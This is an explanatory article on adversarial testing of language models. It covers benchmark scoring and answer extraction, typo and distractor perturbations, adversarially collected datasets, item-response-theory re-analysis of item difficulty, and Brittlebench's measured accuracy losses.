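# Adversarial testing of language models with typos and crafted inputs, and what it shows that benchmark accuracy does not

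## What an accuracy score measures and what adversarial testing changes

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Adversarial testing means altering test questions, or searching for new ones, to find inputs on which the model fails. The usual way to measure a model's abilities is a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks. Each question and its accepted answer form an item, and accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly. Developers publish accuracy figures when they release a model, and researchers use them to rank models.

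Most benchmark items are correctly spelled, complete, and free of irrelevant material. Real users make typos and paste in unneeded text, and some deliberately try to make the model fail. Adversarial tests imitate these conditions. Some add typos or distracting sentences to existing items. In others, a tester reads the model's reply and then writes a harder question.

### How a benchmark produces a score

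A benchmark might include the question "A shop has 24 pencils. It sells 9 and then buys 15 more. How many pencils does it have?", with the accepted answer 30. A testing program puts the question in a prompt, the full text that the model receives, which usually also includes an instruction about the form of the answer and sometimes a few solved examples. The model writes a response, up to a maximum length. An extractor, often a short pattern-matching program, finds the final answer in the response. A scorer records 1 if that answer matches the accepted one and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy is the average of these scores across all the questions.

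The extractor is needed because of what *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls the Key Problem. One answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models, the same systems being tested. Benchmark designers mostly get around this by forcing answers into a closed format, such as a letter or a number, but extraction can still go wrong. Suppose the model writes "24 − 9 = 15 and 15 + 15 = 30, so the shop has 30 pencils, 6 more than at the start." The answer is right, but a rule that takes the last number returns 6, one that takes the number after the first equals sign returns 15, and one that looks for the words "Final answer:" returns nothing.

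Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, collected one set of responses from Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, to the 1,319 test items of GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, and scored the same text using three rules for extracting the answer. Accuracy was 90.37% with the last-number rule, 87.87% with a strict marker rule, and 54.59% with a looser rule that sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. The length limit had an even larger effect. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The extraction result is more troubling because all three rules look reasonable, whereas nobody would choose an eight-token limit for arithmetic.

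Evaluators also have to decide how to score a response that contains no readable answer. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, counts it as wrong, while other pipelines drop it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a case in which the model Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. Its accuracy is 100% if only the readable answers are counted and 0.2% if all 1,000 are.

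The prompt also affects accuracy, and its effect differs between models. Biderman and colleagues compared two common prompt styles on the ARC Challenge science questions. Changing from one to the other raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. The score also depends on how results are averaged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, averaging over subjects instead of over questions changes the result by several percentage points.

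Scoring errors can also affect adversarial tests. If a misspelled question leads a model to format its reply differently, the program that extracts the answer may miss it and record a failure even though the arithmetic was correct. Comparing clean and altered items is informative only if the rest of the pipeline stays the same and someone has checked a sample of the recorded failures.

### What the average leaves out

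An accuracy of 80% does not show which items the model failed or how hard they were. Much of the score can come from items that nearly every model answers correctly. The score also does not show whether the model would have answered the same items correctly if they had been worded differently.

Imagine ten items, each in ten wordings that all have the same accepted answer. Model A answers eight items correctly in every wording and fails the other two in every wording. Model B answers every item correctly in eight wordings out of ten, with the failures spread evenly. Both have an accuracy of 80%, yet A has a gap in what it can do, while B can solve everything and is unreliable throughout. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the two patterns by splitting the variance of the ones and zeros:

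total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models, all of it between items for A and within items for B. A benchmark that presents each item once, in one wording, cannot distinguish A from B. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so their within-item figure also includes some of the randomness from text generation, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

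Similar differences appear in real results. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 post by the US standards institute, describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one made up of word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models' performance varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than it did on the logic problems. NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Readers usually want to know generalized accuracy, but estimates of it are more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population.

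### Changing the input

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input. It is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. Romanou and colleagues also require that the change not remove information needed to answer, since a typo that turns 24 into 42 makes a different problem. They had a language model judge samples of their perturbed items and human experts check the riskiest types. They reported that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Without such a check, a tester may blame the model for errors caused by a damaged question.

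The pencil item can take these forms:

| Form | What the model receives | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A shop has 24 pencils. It sells 9 and then buys 15 more. How many pencils does it have? | 30 |
| Misspelled | A shpo has 24 pencils. It sels 9 and then buys 15 moer. How many pecnils does it have? | 30 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | A shop has 24 pencils. Four of them have no eraser. It sells 9 and then buys 15 more. How many pencils does it have? | 30 |
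| Rewritten after a correct answer | A shop sells 9 of its pencils and then buys 15 more, which brings it to 30. How many did it have at the start? | 24 |

A flip is a change in correctness between two forms of an item, and a negative flip is a change from right to wrong. A model shows a negative flip if it answers 30 to the clean form but subtracts the four pencils and answers 26 to the form with the erasers. Brittleness is the tendency of a model's correctness to change when the wording changes but the task does not.

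A tester can prepare the clean, misspelled and irrelevant-sentence forms before running any model. A test whose inputs are all fixed in advance is static. The rewritten form belongs to an adaptive test, in which the tester chooses the next input based on the model's earlier answers. Here the tester saw that the model had correctly answered 30, then reversed the problem and left 30 in the text to see whether the model would repeat it. This makes the rewritten form a new item rather than a perturbation in the strict sense, so someone has to work out its accepted answer again.

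In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, describes red-teaming as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities and excludes it from its guidance on ordinary evaluations. Much red-teaming concerns safety, such as whether a model can be made to give instructions it should refuse, but the method works equally well on arithmetic.

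### Origins in language processing

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems on SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system answers questions by copying words from a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system correctly answered John Elway, but changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean and his jersey number in an invented "Champ Bowl". Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the accepted answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) gave translation systems text with swapped letters, typing errors and real mistakes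 from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays. One German-to-English system scored 34.22 on clean text on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Its score fell to 3.39 when they swapped one pair of letters in every word of four or more letters, and to 10.68 with the real mistakes. Both changes altered much of the text, with the real mistakes replacing about 40% of the German words. Current models lose far less to typos. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU in tests by Romanou and colleagues.

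Researchers then began to collect new items from people working against a live model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and asked for a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, phrased so that the model would pick the wrong relation. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people checked the successes, and the researchers trained a stronger model on the collected data before starting the next round. Over three rounds, the verified error rate fell from 18.33% to 8.60%, while the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public platform with four tasks, where verified model errors made up between 33% and 44% of the examples. Writers adapt to the model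 while the items are being collected, but the finished test set stays the same for every later model. The test items in *Adversarial NLI* had all fooled a model, so the first-round model scored zero on its own round by construction. A score on items chosen this way does not estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

### Three questions about performance

Discussions of these tests often conflate three measures that give different results. The clean average, which is the ordinary benchmark score, is how often the model answers well-written items correctly. The noisy average is how often it answers correctly when the items contain the mistakes and clutter that real users produce, in realistic proportions. The worst case measures whether someone looking for a failure can find one, so an item counts as correct only if the model answers correctly on every version that the rules allow.

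A model's worst-case accuracy can be far below its average accuracy on both clean and misspelled text. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 clean items correctly, and each item has 20 equally likely misspelled versions. The model gets every misspelled version right for 50 of those 90 items and fails exactly one version of each of the other 40. It fails every version of the remaining ten items. Its accuracy is 90% on the clean items and 88% on average across the misspelled versions, but only 50% in the worst case, where an item counts as correct only if the model gets all 20 versions right.

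The number of failures a tester finds depends on how many attempts they make. The induced failure rate, which safety papers call attack success rate, is the share of cases in which a tester makes the model fail within a stated number of attempts. Among the 90 items above, one random misspelling per item would produce about two failures (2%). Five different misspellings per item would produce about ten (11%), and all 20 would produce 40 (44%). An induced failure rate therefore means almost nothing without the number of attempts.

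Jia and Liang ran a similar experiment, giving the tester more and more freedom. The table shows F1 scores for BiDAF, one of the systems they tested, and for people who answered the same kind of questions.

| Text added to the paragraph | BiDAF (ensemble version) | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| One approved sentence, picked at random | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | 34.2 | 79.5 |
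| Ten words found by repeated queries to the system | 2.7 | not tested |

Jia and Liang attribute much of the drop in human scores to ordinary slips, which count more heavily when only the worst of several results is kept. This selection lowers the score of any test taker that sometimes errs by chance, including a language model that generates its answers with some randomness. The random-sentence row is therefore the fairer comparison between people and machines, and the gap there is still very large.

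Failures found by search may also be specific to the system the tester searched against. The ten-word strings that lowered BiDAF's score to 2.7 left two systems of a different design with scores of 48.8 and 51.1. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) likewise distinguishes perturbations crafted against a particular model from random, naturally occurring noise.

A model can have low sensitivity to wording without being accurate or robust. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as one minus the highest risk over all admissible attacks. It treats stability, which is how little the model's outputs shift under small changes to the input, as a separate property. A model that answered 6 to every version of the pencil item would be perfectly stable on that item but wrong every time.

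Whether worst-case or average performance matters more depends on how the system is used. Kiela and colleagues argue that the worst case is much more interesting than the average for systems in critical settings. That seems right where an attacker has something to gain and can keep trying. For a homework helper or a search tool, average performance on text with ordinary mistakes is probably the better guide, since few users are looking for a spelling that makes the system fail. Kiela and colleagues also concede that purely adversarial collection risks producing unnatural text, and they would combine it with naturally collected data. Measuring average performance on text with mistakes requires knowing what real mistakes look like. The German-to-English system that scored 10.68 on real errors scored only 0.61 when Belinkov and Bisk replaced one letter in every word with a neighbouring key,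 so tests with artificial typos can be badly misleading about what ordinary users would experience.

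## Statistical re-analysis: how easy questions raise reported accuracy

Suppose a test has 70 easy items, which every model answers correctly 98% of the time, and 30 hard ones. Model A gets 40% of the hard items right and model B gets 60%. Because accuracy gives every item the same weight, their scores are

A: 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 40% = 80.6%

B: 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 60% = 86.6%

The 20-point gap between the models on the hard items shrinks to 6 points in overall accuracy. Readers can't tell from model A's overall score of 80.6% that it fails most of the hard items. A model that failed all of them would still score 68.6%.

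The mix of easy and hard items can also change which model scores higher. Suppose model X answers 99% of easy items and 40% of hard ones correctly, while model Y answers 90% and 55%. With 70 easy and 30 hard items, X leads 81.3% to 79.5%. With 30 easy and 70 hard items, Y leads 65.5% to 57.7%.

Researchers can look for these effects without writing new questions. They take the answers many models have already given to a benchmark, estimate how hard each item is, and recompute the scores. This measures only differences between items, not the effect of wording.

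### Estimating difficulty from the answers

The obvious measure of difficulty is the share of models that fail an item, but that share depends on which models took the test. An item that half of a strong group fails is harder than one that half of a weak group fails. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, handles this by estimating the difficulty of items and the ability of test takers together, from the same answers. Its two-parameter version gives the probability P that a model answers an item correctly:

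P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 50%. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises as ability passes difficulty. The function exp is the exponential function. With a = 1, b = 1 and θ = 3, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so P is 1/1.135, or about 88%.

The table applies the formula, with a = 1, to a model of ability 3 and a stronger model of ability 4.

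| Item difficulty b | P at ability 3 | P at ability 4 | Difference | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 0.018 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 0.105 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 0.250 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points | 0.105 |

The last column is Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of ability. It is highest when difficulty matches ability. The item with difficulty −1 gives about a fourteenth as much information as the item with difficulty 3, although both count equally towards accuracy. Very hard items also give little information, because nearly every model fails them.

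A program fits the formula by searching for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. An ability of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to other numbers from the same fit.

This approach helps most when models have not answered the same questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that cannot share patient data and so test models on different sets of questions. A higher average at one hospital may mean a better model or easier questions. Security tests have the same problem when the evaluator adjusts the difficulty of the attacks to each model. Truong and colleagues fitted item response models to the answers of 172 language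 models on 22 datasets. Much of the power to predict held-out answers came from knowing the question rather than the model.

The simplest version of the model, with discrimination fixed at 1, predicted held-out answers as well as versions with more parameters, probably because 172 test takers are too few to estimate the extra parameters. Estimates of difficulty are therefore more reliable than estimates of discrimination.

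### Benchmarks that strong models have outgrown

A test is saturated when strong models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for saturation in 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using the answers of 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 and four much weaker models. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0.

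One of the easiest examples, with a difficulty of −2.15, asks how long the Earth takes to go round the Sun. A harder one, with a difficulty of 1.73, asks for a program that counts pairs of numbers that also appear in reverse order. Under the two-parameter formula with a = 1, a model of ability 3 would answer the Earth question correctly 99% of the time and the programming task 78% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated how fast the chance of a correct answer was still rising with ability at the best model's level. On GSM8K, the word-problem benchmark, the average slope was 0.0038, so at that rate one more unit of ability would add less than half a percentage point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it would add about 1.4 points. The strongest models in the study date from around 2024, and newer ones presumably have less room left to improve.

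There is a complication in the claim that even the hardest items lie far below the best models. Zhou and colleagues used a four-parameter formula:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing rate c is the chance that a very weak model answers an item correctly. The ceiling d, called feasibility, is the highest chance that any model can reach. If strong models fail an item, the fit can either raise the item's difficulty, b, or lower d. If it lowers d, the item still looks easy because b stays low.

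TheoremQA, a benchmark of science questions that require theorems, has an average difficulty of only 0.65 but an average ceiling of 0.50. For an item with the benchmark's average parameters, the formula gives a model of ability 3 a 47% chance of success, so such items are not easy for it in the ordinary sense, even though its ability is well above their difficulty. With a ceiling of 1 and the other parameters unchanged, the chance would be 93%.

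Zhou and colleagues attribute low ceilings mostly to vague or badly designed questions, but some of these questions may be too hard for all 12 models. Each question also has only 12 right-or-wrong answers, which are very few for estimating four parameters. The four-parameter version of their method predicted 80.0% of held-out answers, only slightly more than the 79.5% predicted by the one-parameter version. The saturation finding looks solid for GSM8K, the ARC Challenge science questions and HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of everyday scenes, where the average ceilings are above 0.9. It is much less certain for TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond.

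### What changes when difficulty counts

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) replaces accuracy with an estimate of ability and chooses questions to suit the model. The method first estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of 102 models on six benchmarks. Every new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the program updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability level, which is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The questions are chosen to measure the model precisely rather than to make it fail.

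Hofmann and colleagues tried the method on versions of six models saved at successive stages of training. The accuracy of one model, OLMo2-7B, on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level for the last 30% of training, but its ability, estimated from 500 selected items, kept rising to the end. The model was still improving on harder items, which accuracy on a mostly easy set did not show.

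The re-analysis also checked whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another meant to test the same skill. Predictions based on accuracy on 100 random items were off by 16.9 ranks on average. Using ability estimates, which account for item difficulty and discrimination, reduced the error to 10.6 ranks with random items and 8.7 with adaptively selected ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ability estimates rather than from adaptive selection.

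It takes less computation to drop uninformative items once and give every model the same shorter test. Hofmann and colleagues compared their adaptive selection method with a hard version of ARC Challenge made with SMART, a filtering method by Gupta and colleagues. They measured how consistently scores rose during training, where 1 means every later version scored higher. The filtered set reached 0.88, and adaptive selection with the same number of items reached 0.97. Scores on the filtered set also fluctuated more than three times as much from one saved version to the next. A fixed set of hard items suits models in one range of ability, but a model moves through many ranges during training.

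If none of the 102 original models solved an item, the fit cannot determine how hard it is, so all such items receive the same maximum difficulty. Adaptive selection soon gives these items to a new model that is stronger than all the original ones, and the estimate loses precision until someone refits the parameters with newer models.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, use a points system instead of a probability formula. Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, has also appeared as RankLLM. The program divides each question's difficulty score among the models that solved it, and each model's competency score among the questions it failed. It repeats these steps, adding a small constant to every score, until the scores stabilize. A model's competency score therefore rises most when it solves questions that good models fail, and a question's difficulty score rises most when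 a model that rarely fails gets it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues applied it to 30 models and 35,550 questions. The new ranking mostly matched the ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so roughly one pair of models in thirteen changed order. In the most striking reversal, Qwen2-0.5B, with 20.2% accuracy, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.49%. They attribute this to the hard questions, of which Qwen answered 5.5% correctly and DeepSeek 2.4%.

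That reversal is weak evidence of hidden ability. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model that picks at random from four options gets 25% right. EIP does not correct for guessing, and if only one model answers a question correctly, it receives the question's entire difficulty score even if it guessed. The differences among the top models are more credible. Gemini-1.5-Pro overtook GPT-4o despite its lower accuracy because it answered 5% more of the medium and hard questions correctly.

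In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine the benchmarks rather than the models' scores. They estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, rescaled each set so that its easiest item was at 0 and its hardest at 1, and compared the difficulties with the same number of evenly spread values. They measured the mismatch as the average distance the items would have to move to become evenly spread. For example, four items at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 would have to move to 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, an average distance of 0.24.

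Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10. The mismatch was 0.164 for the mathematics set MATH-500 and 0.178, the highest value, for the school science test ScienceQA. Sun and colleagues also prove that the gap between two models on a benchmark differs from their gap on the evenly spread target by at most L times the mismatch, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the difficulty scale. If the gap never changes faster than 30 points over the full scale, MATH-500 can distort it by at most 0.164 × 30, or about 4.9 points. A model that leads by more than this on the evenly spread target would therefore also lead on MATH-500.

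Because difficulty is rescaled separately for each benchmark, the measure can't show whether a whole benchmark is easy. A set of only simple sums could have a mismatch of zero if their difficulties were evenly spread from the easiest to the hardest. A surplus of hard items also raises the measure as much as a surplus of easy ones, so a high value indicates an uneven mix but not necessarily the problem in the opening example.

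Sun and colleagues also tested whether a more even mix of difficulty changes rankings. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they removed items from overrepresented difficulty levels and compared the resulting ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient, where 1 means the same order) rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 when they removed the same number of items at random. Much of the gain came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and the correlations for three other benchmarks did not change. For most of these benchmarks, the uneven mix therefore had little effect on the ranking of models that differed widely in size and skill.

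The result is different when the models are close in ability. Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 most informative of their 41,871 items and compared the resulting ranking with one from public sites where people vote for the better of two replies. When they left out the weak models, the Kendall correlation between the rankings rose from 0.24 with all items to 0.90 with the selected ones. These values correspond to seven models, or 21 pairs, of which 8 were in the opposite order before the selection and 1 after it. The improvement is large, but seven models are few, and the difficulty estimates came from the answers of the same models they then ranked. The votes also reflect which replies people prefer, which is not quite the same as correctness.

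Uneven difficulty can also hide a single model's progress. Eight of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues studied had no items in a continuous stretch of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, had a gap of 0.165. A model that improved only on tasks in that range would not score higher on HumanEval, even if the test were repeated many times.

### Easy for whom?

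All these methods define difficulty by what a particular group of models gets wrong, and Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice of group matters. When they used only models with more than 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 58% of the questions counted as "overly easy". When they used only small or only medium models, more than 30% counted as "impossible". In the full group of 30 models, only 2% of the questions were solved by every model or by none.

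The 58% figure gives a rough idea of how much easy questions can raise the scores of strong models. If every model in a group answers the same 58% of questions correctly, none can score below 58%, and their scores differ only because of the remaining 42%. A model with an overall accuracy of 80% would have answered only 52% of those remaining questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to pick the harder question in each of 70 pairs. EIP's difficulty estimates, based on all 30 models, matched the majority's choice on 90% of the pairs. Counting how many models failed each question matched it on 62.9%, and three versions of item response theory matched it on 50% to 53%, about the rate expected from guessing. EIP's match rate fell to between 39% and 64% when it used models of only one size.

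The 90% figure needs some caution because it comes from the method's developers and depends on majority voting and a rule for near ties. EIP matched the individual judges listed in the main comparison on only 37% to 74% of pairs. There is also contrary evidence from Easy2Hard-Bench, an earlier project that Sun and colleagues cite. Its difficulty estimates from item response theory matched human comparisons better than GPT-4's ratings did. Agreement between human and statistical difficulty evidently varies a good deal with the questions, the models and the fitting method.

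Difficulty labels assigned by people also depend on which questions are being labelled. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) tests Arabic grammar, spelling, word formation, syntax and reading comprehension. Native speakers without special training reviewed the candidate questions, and only those they found challenging enough were kept. Three annotators then labelled 50 of the 150 remaining questions easy, 74 medium and 26 hard. An "easy" question is therefore easy relative to others in a set chosen to challenge native speakers, and the procedure does not ensure that it is easy for language models. The two best of the 35 models averaged 74%, and one of them, Yehia-7B, scored 86.7% on spelling but 53.3% on syntax.

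The claim that easy questions raise a model's score needs evidence from models' answers, because a question that looks easy to a person may not be easy for models. Some questions that look trivial may still separate strong models from weak ones, and every recent model may correctly answer some that look very hard.

### Items chosen because models fail them

Removing easy items to correct reported accuracy introduces its own bias. A test built from one model's failures gives that model a score of zero, as in *Adversarial NLI*, and lowers the scores of other models that fail similar items.

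Selecting items this way can also make equally accurate models look unequal. Suppose models C and D each answer 80 of 100 items correctly. Both fail the same 10 items, and each fails another 10 that the other gets right. If a tester keeps only the 20 items that C failed, C scores 0% and D scores 50%. Keeping the items that D failed would reverse the scores. The 50-point difference comes entirely from which model was used to select the items. Using many models to select them reduces this bias, but the selection still favours models whose errors differ from those of the group.

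Hard subsets also collect questions whose accepted answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked as failing. These faulty items make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. If 20 of 1,000 items are faulty, a model that solves 60% of the other 980 fails 392 of them plus the 20 faulty ones, so faulty items make up about 5% of its failures. The share rises to 29% for a model that solves 95% of the sound items and 67% for one that solves 99%.

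Discrimination helps to find such items. Able models answer a sound item correctly more often than weak ones do, but a wrong accepted answer tends to weaken or reverse this pattern. One HellaSwag item that Zhou and colleagues print has a discrimination of 0.0043, so a model's ability makes almost no difference to whether it answers correctly. The model must choose what a girl talking in her yard does next, and the options include dropping a toy into a lake and showing off a trophy and a piece of skin. It is hard to see what a better model would understand here that a worse one would miss.

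Hofmann and colleagues checked this against an earlier project in which people had searched MMLU for labelling errors. A random sample of 100 items contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled items, compared with 0.01 among 100 items selected by their adaptive method. The method multiplies an item's information by the square of its discrimination, so it rarely selects items that don't separate strong from weak models.

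A method that rewards difficulty alone has no such protection. EIP gives a question with a wrong answer key a high difficulty score when good models fail it, and a poor model that happens to give the same wrong answer earns that score. Zhang and colleagues exclude questions that every model failed, which removes some faulty ones but not those that a single model "solved". Someone therefore has to read the hardest questions before counting failures on them against a model.

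### When "inflated" is the right word

A score is inflated, in the sense that a lower number would be correct, when models get credit for answers they could not work out. On four-option questions, a model that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 80%. Answers that leaked into the training data have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues point to unusually high guessing rates as a possible sign of leaks. For example, a psychology question about lost memories that returned under electrical stimulation of the brain has an estimated guessing rate of 0.75, and its text is available online. A high guessing rate is only a reason to look further, because weak models could also solve an item for legitimate reasons.

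A score can also be called "inflated" when someone uses it as evidence about harder work than the test contains. If the developer of model A presented 80.6% as the model's accuracy on problems like the 30 hard ones, the figure would be about twice the true one. Easy items cause this error only when the developer presents the result this way. For a service whose users ask 70 easy questions for every 30 hard ones, 80.6% is the right estimate, and the accuracy on hard items alone would be far too low. Sun and colleagues likewise count an uneven spread of difficulty as a fault only when it doesn't match the test's purpose.

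Ability estimates are better than accuracy for comparing strong models and tracking progress, but a user can't tell from an ability of 3 how often the model will be wrong. The simplest and most useful report for that purpose gives the number of items and the accuracy at each level of difficulty. For model A, that would be 98% on 70 easy items and 40% on 30 hard ones. Readers could then weight these accuracies by the mix of questions they expect to ask.

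## Controlled experiments with typos and other surface changes

To measure the effect of a typo or other surface change, researchers run the model on a clean and an altered version of each question and keep the rest of the pipeline the same. They need new runs because stored answers can't show how the model would have answered the same question with a typo. If accuracy differs by more than it ordinarily varies between runs, the difference comes from the alteration.

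### How a misspelling reaches the model

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it, and the model works with a learned list of numbers for each token, not with letters. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by joining characters that often occur together in a large sample of text, then joining the results into longer pieces. Common words usually become a single token, while rare strings are split into several.

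Suppose a tiny tokenizer has learned six joins, which it always applies in the same order. The table shows how it tokenizes "pencils" and a misspelling of it.

| Join | pencils | pecnils |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p · e · n · c · i · l · s | p · e · c · n · i · l · s |
| e + n | p · en · c · i · l · s | no match |
| p + en | pen · c · i · l · s | no match |
| c + i | pen · ci · l · s | no match |
| l + s | pen · ci · ls | p · e · c · n · i · ls |
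| ci + ls | pen · cils | no match |
| pen + cils | pencils | no match |

A tokenizer with a small vocabulary might turn "pencils" into one token and "pecnils" into six. Real vocabularies contain many thousands of pieces, so most tokenizers would probably split "pecnils" into fewer fragments, and different models would split it differently. The model can often work out from the fragments and the surrounding words that the text is about pencils, because its training text also contained misspellings.

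### Fifteen changes to eight benchmarks

Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues at Meta and two universities, is the broadest of these experiments. The 23 October 2026 revision covers six multiple-choice tests, the programming test HumanEval and the GSM8K word problems. Its fifteen changes fall into four families, illustrated here with the pencil item.

| Family | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
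| Word-level | Typos, missing function words, split or merged words, extra spaces | A shop has 24 pen cils. |
| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or new lines at each end | """""A shop has 24 pencils … """"" |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | This matters a lot to me. A shop has 24 pencils. |
| Paraphrase | Three kinds of rewording by GPT-4o | There are 24 pencils in a shop. |

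The default settings are severe. Each word has a 50% chance of a typo, although the program leaves equations alone.

GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered with typos, missing function words, split words or merged words. It flagged five, including some in which the change had damaged a phrase such as "greater than", and this is the basis for the claim that 99.8% of altered questions kept all crucial information. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. If GPT-5 flagged almost nothing in that sample too, the experts must have flagged about 6% of it, which is hard to reconcile with a damage rate of only 0.2%.

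Some of the measured loss may come from broken questions. If 6% of the questions had become unanswerable, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 79% accuracy to a 25% guessing rate on them, its overall accuracy would drop by about 3 points. This is an extreme case, because a model can often answer a question that an expert considers damaged.

The next table gives each model's average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests and the percentage points it lost under five of the changes. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

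| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos | Missing function words | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −3.2 |

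Among word-level changes, inserting runs of spaces into the text caused the largest loss for Opus, 6.5 points, while typos caused the largest for GPT-5, 9.3 points. The losses also vary widely between tests. Opus lost roughly 2% to typos on MMLU but an average of 4.3 points over all six tests. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests, the 95% interval for the worst word-level loss ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The headline 21% loss comes from putting quotation marks around prompts given to Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest of the main models.

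GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 9.3 points under every change except padding, including 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation. No other model in the main comparison lost more than 1.1 points from those spaces. Since GPT-5's losses were similar under mild and severe changes, they may have a common cause other than the wording, such as a difference in how often the model gave a readable answer.

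Changes also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). A single change produced a different order in 63% of cases, though one swap between neighbours was enough to count. With typos, the average rank correlation with the clean order was 0.82, about the same as swapping the models in three neighbouring pairs (0.83). When the prompt included a few solved examples, the correlation rose to 0.95, which is closer to a single swap. The order is therefore unreliable for choosing between two models with similar clean scores, but a large gap will usually remain despite a few typos.

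Llama 3.3-70B's score on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to an average of 1.8% under word-level changes. The models copied the errors into their programs. One wrote a line containing "numbe r" and "i nt", which cannot run, although the intended calculation was correct. This is a failure for anyone who wants working code, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understood the task. On GSM8K, the same model's score fell only 3.2 points under word-level changes, and it rose 11.8 points under augmentation.

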